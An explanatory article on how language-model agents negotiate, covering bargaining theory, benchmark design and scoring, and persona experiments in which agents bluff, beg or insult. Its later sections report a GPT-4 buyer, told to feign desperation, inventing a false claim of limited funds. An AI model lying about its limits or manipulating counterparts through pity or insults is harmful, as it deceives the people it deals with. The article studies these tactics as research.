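# Bluffing, Feigned Desperation and Human Biases in Negotiation by Language-Model Agents

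## What terms does a reader need to follow a negotiation?

A language-model negotiating agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that bargains with another party by writing messages and offers. Since about 2023, researchers have studied whether such agents get good terms, whether they deceive, and whether they repeat the mistakes people make when they haggle. The vocabulary for judging the results comes from economics and business-school teaching on negotiation, and is much older than the models.

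A general-purpose model becomes a negotiator once someone gives it a role, a goal, some private information and a channel to a counterpart (the other party, which may be a second model, a script or a person). *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) does this with a written instruction that names the model's role, lists what it owns and sets its goal, such as selling an object for as much as possible. The instruction also includes a number that the other side never sees, such as what the object cost to make. At each turn the model writes its reasoning, a message and a formal offer in separate labelled fields, and a program passes on only the message and the offer. Outside the laboratory, the agent also has a principal, the person or firm it bargains for.

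### One sale in numbers

The price game in that study has a seller who values an object at 40 and a buyer who values it at 60. Suppose the object is a used bicycle and the values are in dollars. The seller has a standing offer of $40 from a dealer, and the buyer can get an equally good bicycle from a shop for $60. These are their outside options, meaning what each party gets if the two make no deal. Negotiation teachers call the outside option a BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, traces the acronym to *Getting to Yes*, the handbook by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton, and corrects some common misreadings of it. A BATNA can itself be a negotiated deal with somebody else, as the dealer's offer is here, and people who say they have no BATNA have a bad one.

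A party's outside option determines its reservation price, the worst price it would still accept. *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching sheet by Rowe, defines the reservation price as the point at which the alternative becomes preferable to starting or continuing the negotiation. The seller's reservation price is $40 and the buyer's is $60. The prices in between form the zone of possible agreement. If the dealer had offered the seller $65, the seller's minimum would be above the buyer's maximum, and they could not settle unless one of those limits changed.

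The surplus is the buyer's maximum minus the seller's minimum, here 60 − 40 = 20. Any deal inside the zone produces the whole 20, and the price only determines how the buyer and seller split it. Each side's payoff is the distance between the price and its own limit, so at a price of 44 the seller gets 44 − 40 = 4 and the buyer gets 60 − 44 = 16.

The usual reference point for judging a price is the Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. At a price of 44, the seller gains 4 and the buyer gains 16, so the product is 64. At 50, each gains 10 and the product is 100, the highest any price can give. Neither party is entitled to this even split. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) explains that the Nash solution is the midpoint whenever both sides get nothing from a failed negotiation and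 value each extra dollar equally.

### Patience and the last word

Something other than the two limits of the zone must determine whether two sensible parties settle on 44, 50 or another price inside it. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that if both parties know the limits, then at any price between them at least one party would have accepted a worse price, and the other knows it.

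In the ultimatum game, the rules determine which player has the bargaining power. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers the other, the responder, a share. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The textbook prediction comes from working backwards. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount because it is better than nothing, and the proposer foresees this and offers the smallest possible unit. The player who makes the last offer therefore has all the power. If the rules add a round in which the responder can make a counteroffer that the proposer must take or leave, the prediction reverses, and with ten units to divide, the responder asks for nine and gets them.

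Most haggling has no fixed last round, a case Rubinstein (1982) analysed in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, with no limit on the number of rounds, but a share is worth less to them the later it arrives. Each player's patience is measured by a discount factor, d1 for the first proposer and d2 for the other. A player with d = 0.9 values a dollar that arrives one round later at 90 cents today.

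The solution takes only a few lines. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 2 can always refuse and propose next round, which is worth d2·y today, so player 1 must offer that much and no more: x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning y = 1 − d1·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

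The argument depends on ruling out empty threats. Ray's lecture notes *Binding Agreements I* (2006) show that any division can be stable if players may threaten refusals they would not carry out. If players can make only threats they would carry out, only this division is stable.

With both sides at 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 53%. The small excess over half comes from going first, and it shrinks toward zero as both sides become more patient. If the proposer's patience falls to 0.6 while the other side stays at 0.9, the share drops to 0.1/0.46, or 22%. In the bicycle sale, with the seller proposing first, this impatience lowers the price from about 50.50 to about 44.35, very near the price of 44 that looked so poor above. Rubinstein also treated the case in which each round of delay costs a fixed amount. The result there is even harsher, since a first proposer with the lower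 cost takes the whole pie, while one with the higher cost gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost.

The players in this model agree in the first round, so nobody actually waits. Their impatience still affects the deal because each knows what would happen if the offer failed.

### Ways of sounding desperate

In theory, "I cannot pay more" and "I must have this today" have opposite effects, though both sound like they come from someone in a weak position.

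"I cannot pay more" is a claim about a reservation price. Suppose the buyer says that $48 is the limit and the seller believes it. The zone now appears to run from $40 to $48, and an even split gives a price of $44. The buyer gains $16 instead of the $10 that the true midpoint would have given. The claim helps the speaker if the counterpart believes it and it isn't too extreme. If the buyer claims a limit of $38, the seller goes back to the dealer and the whole surplus of $20 is lost.

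It is hard to make a counterpart believe a stated limit. In Schelling's example, a buyer wants to persuade a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. Because it is easier to prove something true than something false, Schelling advises the buyer to make the claim true, for instance through a binding bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more. A bargaining agent can serve the same purpose. If a board authorises its agent to spend no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the agent cannot agree to a higher price. This strengthens the board's position, but only if the seller knows about it. A limit in a language model's private instructions does not look binding to the counterpart, who cannot check the agent's claim about it.

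Someone who says "I must have this today" is claiming to have little patience, and loses money if the other side believes it, as the fall from 53% to 22% shows. Urgency can also hurt a buyer by worsening the outside option. If the shop is closed and the buyer needs a bicycle by evening, the buyer's maximum may rise from 60 to 80, which raises the midpoint from 50 to 60. Sebenius describes how the other side can use delay. A party whose finances improve with time, while delay is bankrupting the counterpart, may do best to keep talking and keep refusing. A buyer who says "I only have $48 and I need it today" is therefore making one claim that pushes the price down and another that pushes it up.

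Begging appeals to pity or a sense of fairness without stating a limit or a deadline, as in "Please, I am in real trouble, have a heart." Rubinstein's formula has no term for pity or fairness. Begging should have no effect on a counterpart who cares only about money, unless it accidentally reveals that the speaker is poor, which may help, or in a hurry, which hurts. It can work on a counterpart who gives some weight to the other side's welfare, as many people do. In ultimatum games played for real money, responders often refuse offers they find insultingly low, which a player who cared only about money would never do.

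Feigned desperation means pretending to be in great need to win concessions, and it can use any of these appeals. Bianchi and colleagues produce it with a persona prompt, an instruction that gives the model a character or manner. The buyer's prompt reads, "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to spend less ZUP" (ZUP is the game's invented currency). This instructs the model to beg and includes no spending limit or deadline, but a model could easily invent either while following it. A better price in an experiment might then come from the seller's pity or from the seller believing a lie about the budget.

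### Bluffing, lying and keeping quiet

A bluff is a false or misleading claim about one's own limits, alternatives or intentions. A lie is a deliberate false statement about anything. The buyer who says "$48 is all I can pay" when the true limit is $60 is both bluffing and lying. A seller who knows the frame is cracked and denies it is lying but not bluffing, because the claim is about the goods. Withholding means keeping quiet about something true that would hurt one's position, as when the buyer declines to name a maximum.

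A misleading truth is a statement that is accurate but gives the listener a false impression. Someone haggling over a bicycle might truthfully say "A friend of mine paid $45 for one of these" without mentioning that the friend's bicycle had no wheels. Miceli-Barone and colleagues score such statements 1 on their honesty scale, between outright lies at 0 and withholding information at 2. The scale goes up to 4, for full helpfulness even against one's own interest. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, explains why a separate category is needed. Whether a statement is a lie depends on the accepted meaning of its words, but whether it deceives depends on how the audience interprets them. For example, a seller who falsely says "this is my absolute lowest price" is lying, but does not deceive an experienced buyer who disregards the claim.

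People disagree about how serious such lies are. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993) considers a house seller who says $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price while knowing that a lower one would do, and concludes that this is a lie by standard definitions. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 06-439* (2006) treats understating one's willingness to make concessions as posturing, not as a false statement of material fact. The two positions are compatible because the ABA was deciding what a lawyer's professional duty forbids, not what the word "lie" means. Claims about intentions are harder to classify. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to twenty but announces that he will not go above sixteen, and a seller who knows the buyer would pay twenty. If the seller gives in, it is hard to name any fact about which the buyer misled him.

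Miceli-Barone and colleagues use "lying" and "honesty" as metaphors when describing language models and do not attribute real intentions to the software. A researcher can check whether an agent's message matches the facts in its instruction. For example, the message might give a limit of 48 when the instruction gives 60. Credulity is how readily a party accepts claims that it cannot check. A researcher can likewise look for it in the replies and concessions that follow such a claim.

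### When a departure from the textbook is a bias

A responder who turns down $5 out of $100 departs from textbook play, but the refusal serves their own ends if they would rather get nothing than reward a stingy proposer. A negotiation can also fail without either side making a mistake. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about bargaining in which each side alone knows its own limit. It shows that if people must join willingly and have no reason to misreport their limits, no bargaining procedure can guarantee in general that every worthwhile deal goes through.

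A bias is a departure that runs in the same direction in game after game and depends on a factor that doesn't affect what the parties stand to gain. The natural test is to change that factor, keep the payoffs the same, and see whether the outcome changes. For example, quoting every amount in cents instead of dollars should not change how two parties divide the surplus.

Anchoring is the influence of the first number mentioned on later judgments and on the final price. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in people as relying too heavily on an initial piece of information. In bargaining, it is hard to tell how much reliance is too much, because an opening price can be informative. Sellers with high costs tend to open high, so a buyer who does not know the seller's minimum can learn something from an opening price of $70, and some movement towards that number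 is sensible. Only movement beyond what the buyer could reasonably infer from the price counts as bias. If a model is instructed only to make money, turning down a profitable offer is harder to justify than it would be for a person, but learning from an opening price is just as reasonable.

All this became practical when people began to delegate to agents. In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues reasoned that agents acting for users would eventually have to negotiate for them, and some agents now buy and sell on people's behalf. By 2026, Miceli-Barone and colleagues were writing about assistants that have access to email, web browsers and cloud systems and can take irreversible actions. A principal who gives such an agent a number like the buyer's 60 can gain or lose money depending on what the agent reveals about it, what it claims instead, and how much of the other side's replies it accepts.

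## How are negotiation tests for language models built and scored?

A negotiation test turns a sale like the bicycle example into a game that a computer can run hundreds of times. Its designers write a scenario, give each side private numbers, set the message format and the number of turns, decide what ends the game, choose who the model negotiates with, and decide how to score the outcome. Some of these choices change the result as much as swapping the model does.

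Bianchi and colleagues built NegotiationArena, an open-source platform for such tests, and ran three games on it. The price game is the sale described earlier, with a seller at 40 and a buyer at 60. The buyer has 100 ZUP to spend, the seller makes the first offer, and the two have ten rounds to agree. In the resource exchange, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y, and each player's goal is to maximise its total resources within eight rounds. In the ultimatum game, one player holds $100 and the two must agree on a split. Unlike in the textbook version, either player can make counteroffers for up to eight rounds, though both still get nothing if they never agree.

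### Private numbers and goals

A poor score can have little to do with bargaining if the agent misreads its private limit as a target. In 20% of its price games, GPT-3.5 took the seller's instruction to mean that it should sell for exactly 40, the production cost, for a payoff of zero. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which in early trials sometimes treated its minimum acceptable price as a target. Repeating in the prompt that the minimum was absolute largely fixed this.

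The goal can be ambiguous too. If a unit of X counts as much as a unit of Y, every unit one player gains in the resource exchange is a unit the other loses. GPT-4 often wrote that it wanted to "diversify" and offered 10 X for 3 Y, which would leave it seven units worse off under the scoring rule. That is bad bargaining if only the total matters, but a person given the same instruction might also have assumed that a balanced holding was worth something.

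In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), each agent gets a private payoff table listing the permitted outcomes on each issue and the points each is worth. On some issues the two sides want opposite things, as a landlord and a tenant do over rent. On others they want the same thing without knowing it. The issues can also carry different weights for each side. If the landlord cares mostly about the rent and the tenant mostly about the moving date, both gain when each gives way on the matter it cares less about. The games therefore test whether an agent can find a deal that is better for both sides, as well as whether it can bargain for a better price. If the two sides leave even one issue unsettled, both score zero.

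### Messages and endings

A NegotiationArena agent writes its reasoning, message and offer in tagged fields, along with its answer to the last offer and its own name, resources and goal. It restates the last three every turn because the models otherwise sometimes invented resources or goals. The program hides these three fields and the reasoning from the other side, so the agent can plan privately and researchers can later compare its plan with its message. In one plan, GPT-4 wrote that it "should be careful not to reveal too much" about its resources.

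Later tests keep this separation. The buyer prompt in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) asks for a Thought, a Talk and an Action, and the action must be buy, reject, deal or quit. Deng and colleagues also separate each agent's strategy from its message, but they limit the message to an offer, an acceptance, a rejection, a counteroffer or an end to the conversation. An agent in their game cannot beg, and it can signal a small budget only by making low offers. The format therefore determines which tactics a test can detect.

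The rule for ending a game matters just as much. A NegotiationArena game ends as soon as either player accepts, and all the models had trouble with this rule. Davidson and colleagues instead record a "soft" agreement when the two agents' private notes match and a "hard" one when both agents have also sent a fixed agreement phrase. When Claude 2 negotiated against itself, it reached soft agreement in 61% of games and hard agreement in 26%. GPT-3.5 reached 46% and 40%, so it ranks below Claude 2 on soft agreement but above it on hard agreement.

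### Win rate, payoff and deal rate

NegotiationArena has two main scores. The win rate is the share of non-tied games in which an agent ends up with more than its counterpart. The average payoff covers all games, including failed ones.

An agent can have a perfect win rate and still earn less on average than it would by splitting the money evenly. In an invented example, an agent plays ten ultimatum games for $100 each and demands $70 every time. The counterpart accepts seven times, and three games end with no deal. The agent's average payoff is (7 × 70 + 3 × 0)/10 = $49, compared with $50 if it had split the money evenly every time. But it has won seven games out of seven, because the win rate excludes ties and the three failed games are ties at zero. An agent that always splits evenly has no win rate, because all its games are ties.

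The average of $49 is also incomplete. An agent that accepted $49 in all ten games would have the same average without losing a deal, whereas the aggressive agent and its counterparts together missed out on $300 by failing to agree in three games. To tell the two agents apart, readers need separate figures for the deal rate (70%) and the payoff in completed deals ($70), which multiply to give the $49 average.

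In the resource exchange game, GPT-4 won more often than Claude 2.1 as second player, but Claude 2.1 had the higher average payoff, 2.45 against 1.38. The players start with 30 units each, so these figures appear to be net gains. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's tendency to give up many common units for a few scarce ones lowered its average payoff. In one of their persona experiments, a high win rate also came with an unremarkable average payoff.

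Scores that count only completed deals overstate the performance of agents that often fail to reach one. In Davidson and colleagues' single-issue games where both sides wanted the same outcome, GPT-4 playing itself got 0.99 of the maximum payoff when it reached a deal. It did so in only 58% of games, so its average over all games was 0.57. Claude 2 reached deals in 75% of games but accepted mediocre terms, and averaged 0.46.

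The deal rate on its own has the opposite weakness, since an agent that accepts any price within its limit closes plenty of deals. Deng and colleagues therefore use two measures. Gains from trade adds up both sides' payoffs and ignores the price. Normalised price bias measures where the price falls:

price bias = (price − seller's minimum)/(buyer's maximum − seller's minimum) − 1/2

For the bicycle sold at $44, this is 4/20 − 1/2 = −0.3, which favours the buyer. A price of $56 gives +0.3. If a test averages these signed values, an agent that is exploited as often as it exploits others can look as fair as one that always settles at the midpoint.

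A principal may also care about more than the price. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) argues that scores based on profit alone miss how much a buyer wants the item. A parent who needs a child's bicycle before a birthday would rather pay a few dollars more than come home without one. The paper's proposed measure is mainly for buyers, and a matching one for sellers has not yet been developed.

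### Who moves first

Bianchi and colleagues tested the November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, along with Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. They ran 60 negotiations per game for each ordered pair of models. The order determines which model goes first, so any two different models played each game 120 times.

The resource exchange shows why models need to be tested in both orders, since going second affected the outcome far more than which model was playing. Excluding ties, GPT-4 won 76% of games when Claude 2.1 went first, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when GPT-4 went first. Either result alone would suggest that one model was clearly better, but the simple average of the two orders gives GPT-4 a win rate of only 52%.

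The ultimatum game favoured the first player, who, except for GPT-3.5, almost always got more than half. In one published transcript, the second player reasons that on its fourth move it can only accept or reject. The first player therefore makes the last offer, which in theory is worth nearly the whole sum, but the models did not go that far. Claude 2.1 was the most consistent first player and averaged more than $60 against every opponent. The Claude models opened with offers about $10 lower than the GPT models did, which left them more room to concede.

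In the price game, most pairs settled below the midpoint of 50, so buyers did better than sellers. GPT-4 was the best buyer and paid 41 on average, which gave it 19 of the 20 units of surplus. As sellers, all four models got similar prices. Because the seller always opens, it is unclear whether buyers did well because of their role or because they moved second. Davidson and colleagues address this by having every model play both sides and both starting positions, then averaging the results. This makes the ranking fairer, but the average does not show how large the advantage from role or turn order was.

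Bianchi and colleagues concluded in early 2024 that GPT-4 was the best negotiator overall. Around the same time, Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was the strongest when different models played each other, with GPT-4 near the bottom in many categories. The two studies used different games and possibly different model versions. Both rankings are now of historical interest, but their disagreement is a good reason not to trust a ranking from any single set of games.

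### The trouble with another model as counterpart

Self-play, in which the same model runs both sides, costs little to run and needs no outside opponent, but it cannot show which model bargains better over a price. When the two sides' payoffs always add up to one, a model's average score across both sides in completed deals is exactly 0.5 however well it bargains, and only the deal rate varies.

A model's results against its own copy may not carry over to other opponents. In the games that Davidson and colleagues ran, Google's chat-bison reached soft agreement in 19% of games against itself and 43% against other models, while Claude 2's rate fell from 61% to 50%. A model that is generous to its own copy may be exploited by a different model, and one that does badly against itself may still beat weaker opponents. Deng and colleagues, who call their results a proof of concept, report that two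 copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra traded in about 92% of cases, but that rate describes only how the model negotiates with itself.

Playing different models against each other is more informative, but each result then depends on both models. In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered a fair split and GPT-3.5 answered with an impossible exchange of money. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but in the process it ended up offering most of its money, which GPT-3.5 accepted. This would count as a success for GPT-3.5 in a table of payoffs. In another game, Claude 2.1 agreed to hand over $10 that it did not have.

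### A counterpart with known rules

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a test that replaces the second model with a program. For each game, the program draws a hidden type made up of a reservation price, a level of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The researchers know the type, but the agent must infer it from prices and messages. Since every agent faces the same program with the same random draws, any difference in results must come from the agent.

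The program follows fixed formulas. It never accepts an offer beyond its reservation price. Within that limit, acceptance becomes more likely as the offer improves, as the deadline approaches and as the program's urgency rises. If it makes a counteroffer, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + noise

Suppose a simulated seller has a minimum of $40, last asked for $60 and has λ = 0.25. Ignoring noise, its next two asking prices are 60 − 0.25 × 20 = $55 and 55 − 0.25 × 15 = $51.25. Urgency raises λ, and an aggressive stance lowers it. Large concessions by the agent also lower λ, so an agent that concedes quickly gets less in return. After the program chooses its move, a language model (GPT-5.2) puts it into words.

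TERMS-Bench has three kinds of game. In the first, a deal is possible. The second is the same except that the counterpart is in more of a hurry. In the third, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so the right result is no deal. There are also six families of counterpart, which differ in how strongly they react to the agent's offers and in whether their language reveals their stance. For each of the 18 combinations of game and counterpart, an agent plays 25 games in each of four setups, as buyer or seller and with either side opening, for a total of 1,800 games. This design separates role from who opens, two factors that the NegotiationArena price game combines.

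The main score is the agent's average share of the surplus across all games where a deal was possible, counting failed deals as zero. It equals the deal rate multiplied by the average share in completed deals, as in the 0.7 × 70 = 49 example above. Separate measures track deals the agent should have refused, errors in its stated beliefs about the hidden type, and serious violations such as an offer beyond its own limit.

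Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models and three simple programs that concede a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. This selection shows the spread:

| Agent | Share of surplus, all possible deals | Deal rate | Share of surplus in completed deals | Games with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 1.33% |
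| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 1.50% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0% |
| Fixed 30% concession | 0.387 | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0% |

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro would rank first if the models were judged by deal rate. It closed almost every deal but kept about half the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept nearly 70%. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did worse than all three simple programs. GLM-5.1 got the best terms in completed deals but sometimes broke its own limits, which a principal with a strict budget might find unacceptable. Almost no model agreed to a deal in games where none was possible.

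The gap between 0.52 and 0.69 can amount to a substantial difference in earnings. In an extension with simulated trading costs and resale prices, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 scenarios, while the best of the simple programs earned $48,776.

### Tracing a failure to the agent

Using a known counterpart also lets Zhang and colleagues investigate why an agent fell short. They calculate a near-optimal strategy for their simulator and measure how far each agent is from it. They then replay the same games, telling the agent either the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden type at each round or the type itself.

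Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap when it was given the correct probabilities. Once it knew the counterpart's type, it matched and even slightly beat the calculated strategy, which was possible because that strategy is an approximation. It had trouble acting under uncertainty, whereas GPT-4o-mini performed poorly even with full knowledge of the counterpart. A table of payoffs would show only that both agents earned less than they could have, although they would need very different fixes.

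In two pairs of counterpart families, the pricing rules are identical, but one family's language reveals its stance while the other's stays noncommittal. All 13 models got a smaller average share of the surplus when the language was informative. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine models. Extra information should not hurt an agent that is free to ignore it, but Zhang and colleagues think that friendly language led the agents to concede too much.

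This control limits what TERMS-Bench can show about tactics such as bluffing and feigned desperation. The program's formulas use prices, the round and the hidden type, but not the agent's wording, so an agent that pleads poverty gets the same response as one that sends the same price with only "OK". TERMS-Bench can therefore measure how words affect the agent, but not how the agent's words affect anyone else. Testing whether begging or bluffing works requires a counterpart that language can influence, either a person or another model, which adds uncertainty.

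### Invented goods and real listings

NegotiationArena's seller offers an object called X for an invented currency. This keeps outside knowledge from interfering, but it also removes much of what people talk about when they haggle. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to bargain over 1,402 real postings from the classified-ads site Craigslist. Their dataset, CraigslistBargain, has 6,682 conversations between people. The workers discuss scratches and delivery, exaggerate the condition of the goods and appeal to sympathy, as when one buyer mentions a very sick mother and unpaid leave from work.

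The agents bargain over real goods with invented price targets. Both sides see the listing price, and the buyer also gets a private target at 50%, 70% or 90% of it. A target is a price to aim for, not a reservation price. In one sale, a television was listed at $275 with a buyer's target of $192, and the two agreed on $225. The score is 0 at the midpoint between listing and target, $233.50, and the buyer gets 1 for reaching the target. At $225 the buyer gets 8.50/41.50, or about 0.2, and the seller about −0.2. A negative score doesn't mean that the seller lost money, since nobody knows what the television was worth to its owner.

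AmazonHistoryPrice, a dataset that Xia and colleagues compiled in 2024, includes price histories. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses 930 of its listings. One, for an artificial Christmas tree, has a list price of $469.99, a current price of $196.64 and past prices between $174.99 and $549.99, so the list price is a poor guide to what buyers pay. Tests on this dataset usually report more than one score. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), which runs its agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash, reports the buyer's deal rate, total normalised profit and share of the surplus.

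Zhang and colleagues used the same source to check whether their results depended on made-up prices. They reran 11 models with statistics from 831 Amazon products and told the agents what the product was. Relative to the permitted price range, the zone of possible agreement shrank to roughly a tenth of its size, so the public reference price became much more important. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two versions. The extra context tended to help stronger models and hurt weaker ones. This is decent evidence that rankings on abstract goods carry over to real product data, although the models still negotiated against the same program.

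### Judges and missing consequences

Researchers can score a price with arithmetic, but not honesty or tone. For those, they often use a model judge, a language model that reads and scores transcripts. To recognise a bluff about a spending limit, the judge needs the agent's private instructions as well as the public messages. Even then, it may mistake a vague answer for a lie or overlook a statement that is true but misleading. If it makes such errors consistently, running more games will not reveal them, but comparing a sample of its scores with human scores can.

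Some aspects of honesty can be scored by a fixed rule, without a judge. Davidson and colleagues ask each agent to write in its private note which offers it would accept, then check whether its next offer contradicts the note. In self-play, GPT-4's offers were consistent with its notes 91% of the time and Claude 2's 79%. The rule compares only numbers, so it doesn't score anything expressed only in words.

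The scenarios also leave out most of what restrains people in real negotiations. Agents in NegotiationArena's resource-exchange game are told in the prompt that there will be no future rounds, so an agent caught lying doesn't risk its reputation or a later deal. No real money is at stake either. A tactic that works in a single anonymous game could hurt a firm that has to buy from the same supplier next month.

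## Does pretending to be desperate win better terms?

Pretending to be desperate has led to better terms in the experiments that tested it, at least for buyers. Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, though, and in one of them, buyers that bargained hard without begging did just as well.

The best-known evidence comes from a persona experiment on NegotiationArena, in which Bianchi and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 beg from another.

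### One GPT-4 begging from another

Player 1 was always the November 2023 version of GPT-4 with no persona. Player 2 was the same model with either no persona, an instruction to fake desperation and beg, or an instruction to be "cunning and sly" and to insult and humiliate its opponent. Each of the three pairings played each of the three games 80 times, for a total of 720 games. Player 2 always moved second and was always the buyer in the price game.

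GPT-4 played both the desperate and the cunning buyer with some skill. In an example from Bianchi and colleagues, a desperate buyer planned privately to open below the asking price "but not so low as to be unreasonable". It then told the seller that it was in a bind, badly needed the object and "my funds are so limited", and asked for a price of 45. The buyer actually had 100 ZUP, and the persona prompt doesn't mention a budget, so GPT-4 made up that lie itself. A cunning buyer called the seller's price laughable and opened at 10.

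Most of the results appear only as bar charts, but the text and captions give the direction of the effect in each game. In the ultimatum game, where Player 1 holds $100, a Player 2 with no persona almost never got more than half but averaged about $49, so most of those games probably ended in an even split. Both personas made Player 2 far more likely to get more than half. They also raised the win rate and average payoff in the resource exchange, although payoffs there were only a few units on starting holdings of 30.

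In the price game, the plain buyer already paid less than the midpoint of 50 every time, which counts as a win, so a persona could lower the price but not improve the win rate. Bianchi and colleagues report that both personas raised the average payoff here too.

### What the 20% refers to

Bianchi and colleagues claim in the abstract that pretending to be "desolate and desperate" improves payoffs by 20% against the standard GPT-4. They don't say which game this figure comes from, and it doesn't appear in the body of the paper. Standard GPT-4 is the opponent, and the baseline is presumably what Player 2 earned with no persona, though the abstract doesn't specify this.

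The size of a 20% gain depends on the game. In the ultimatum game, it would raise Player 2's average from about $49 to about $59. In the price game, the buyer's payoff can't exceed 20 unless the seller sells at a loss. A 20% gain therefore stays within the zone of possible agreement only if the plain buyer earned 16.67 or less, which means it paid at least 43.33.

In the resource exchange, a 20% improvement from begging would raise a plain player's gain from 2 units to 2.4. That 0.4-unit difference is smaller than the margins of error, 0.5 to 1.2 units, that Bianchi and colleagues give for their other results in this game, each based on 60 games. The 20% is best treated as a rough sign that begging helped, since converting it into an amount of money requires knowing the game.

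### Winning 82% of the time for nothing

With the cunning persona, Player 2 won 82% of the ultimatum games that didn't end in a tie. Yet its average payoff was about $49, the same as with no persona.

Insults won better terms in some games. In one, Player 2 responded to an offer of half by mocking the other side's negotiating skills and demanding at least $70, and it ended up with $65. In other games, the two sides couldn't agree or ran out of turns while they argued, so both got nothing. These games lowered the average payoff but not the win rate.

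If, for example, every completed deal gave Player 2, the cunning player, $65, it would have to reach a deal in about 75% of its 80 games to average $49, and the other 20 would fail. Player 1 would get $35 in each of the 60 completed deals, for an average of about $26 across all 80 games, when a plain opponent would have left it with about half the money. The insults would then have cost Player 1 a lot of money without earning Player 2 any more. They would also have made Player 2's income much less predictable, which matters to a principal who needs this particular deal to go through.

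### What the experiment measures

Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to feign desperation, so their experiment can't show whether it would do so on its own. Only Player 2's instructions change between the conditions, so any change in the outcome reflects how Player 1, which is plain GPT-4, responds to what Player 2 sends. The experiment therefore measures how susceptible Player 1 is to the tactic.

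The experiment doesn't isolate begging as the cause, because the personas changed the offers as well as the words. A buyer who opens at 10 might well pay less than one who opens at 45, even without insults. To separate the two effects, a researcher could send the same series of offers twice, once with pleading and once with neutral text.

Some of the apparent benefit of begging may also reflect how little plain GPT-4 haggled. In the ultimatum game, its first proposals as Player 1 clustered around half the money, and as Player 2 it rarely asked for more. In one published example, it called half "a very generous initial offer" and concluded that it should accept. Any instruction that made Player 2 haggle, even one to ask politely for 60, might have improved on this.

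### Begging compared with hard bargaining

A later study, *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025), includes the comparison that is missing here. The researchers ran 1,737 rounds of the same price game with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model, and gave personas to both sides. They wrote three versions of each persona prompt so that the results wouldn't depend on a single wording.

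The table shows each persona's average results against counterparts with each of the seven personas. The win rate is a share of all rounds, including draws, unlike in NegotiationArena.

| Persona | Price paid as buyer | Win rate as buyer | Price received as seller | Win rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 46.38 | 63% | 55.96 | 65% |
| Desperate | 46.74 | 61% | 47.50 | 44% |
| Cunning | 47.04 | 62% | 55.08 | 64% |
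| Selfish | 49.04 | 55% | 51.57 | 51% |
| No persona | 50.99 | 48% | 47.54 | 33% |
| Altruistic | 52.33 | 44% | 43.63 | 15% |
| Cooperative | 52.39 | 42% | 43.88 | 16% |

Desperate buyers paid 4.25 less on average than buyers with no persona. This raised their average payoff, the gap between the price and the buyer's limit of 60, from 9.01 to 13.26, or by 47%. But competitive buyers, who pressed aggressively and didn't beg, paid slightly less still. Selfish buyers, who relied on logic and conceded only for a good reason, got nearly half of the desperate buyers' improvement without appealing to pity. This suggests that a good part of the benefit of begging comes from holding out for a low price.

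Desperate sellers won more often than sellers with no persona but received the same average price, about 8 less than competitive sellers did. The test may have been unfair to them. Jeon and colleagues print a sample game in which the desperate seller was told to "Beg and plead to lower the ZUP you have to spend", which is a buyer's goal. If other desperate sellers were given the same line, some may have pushed the price down.

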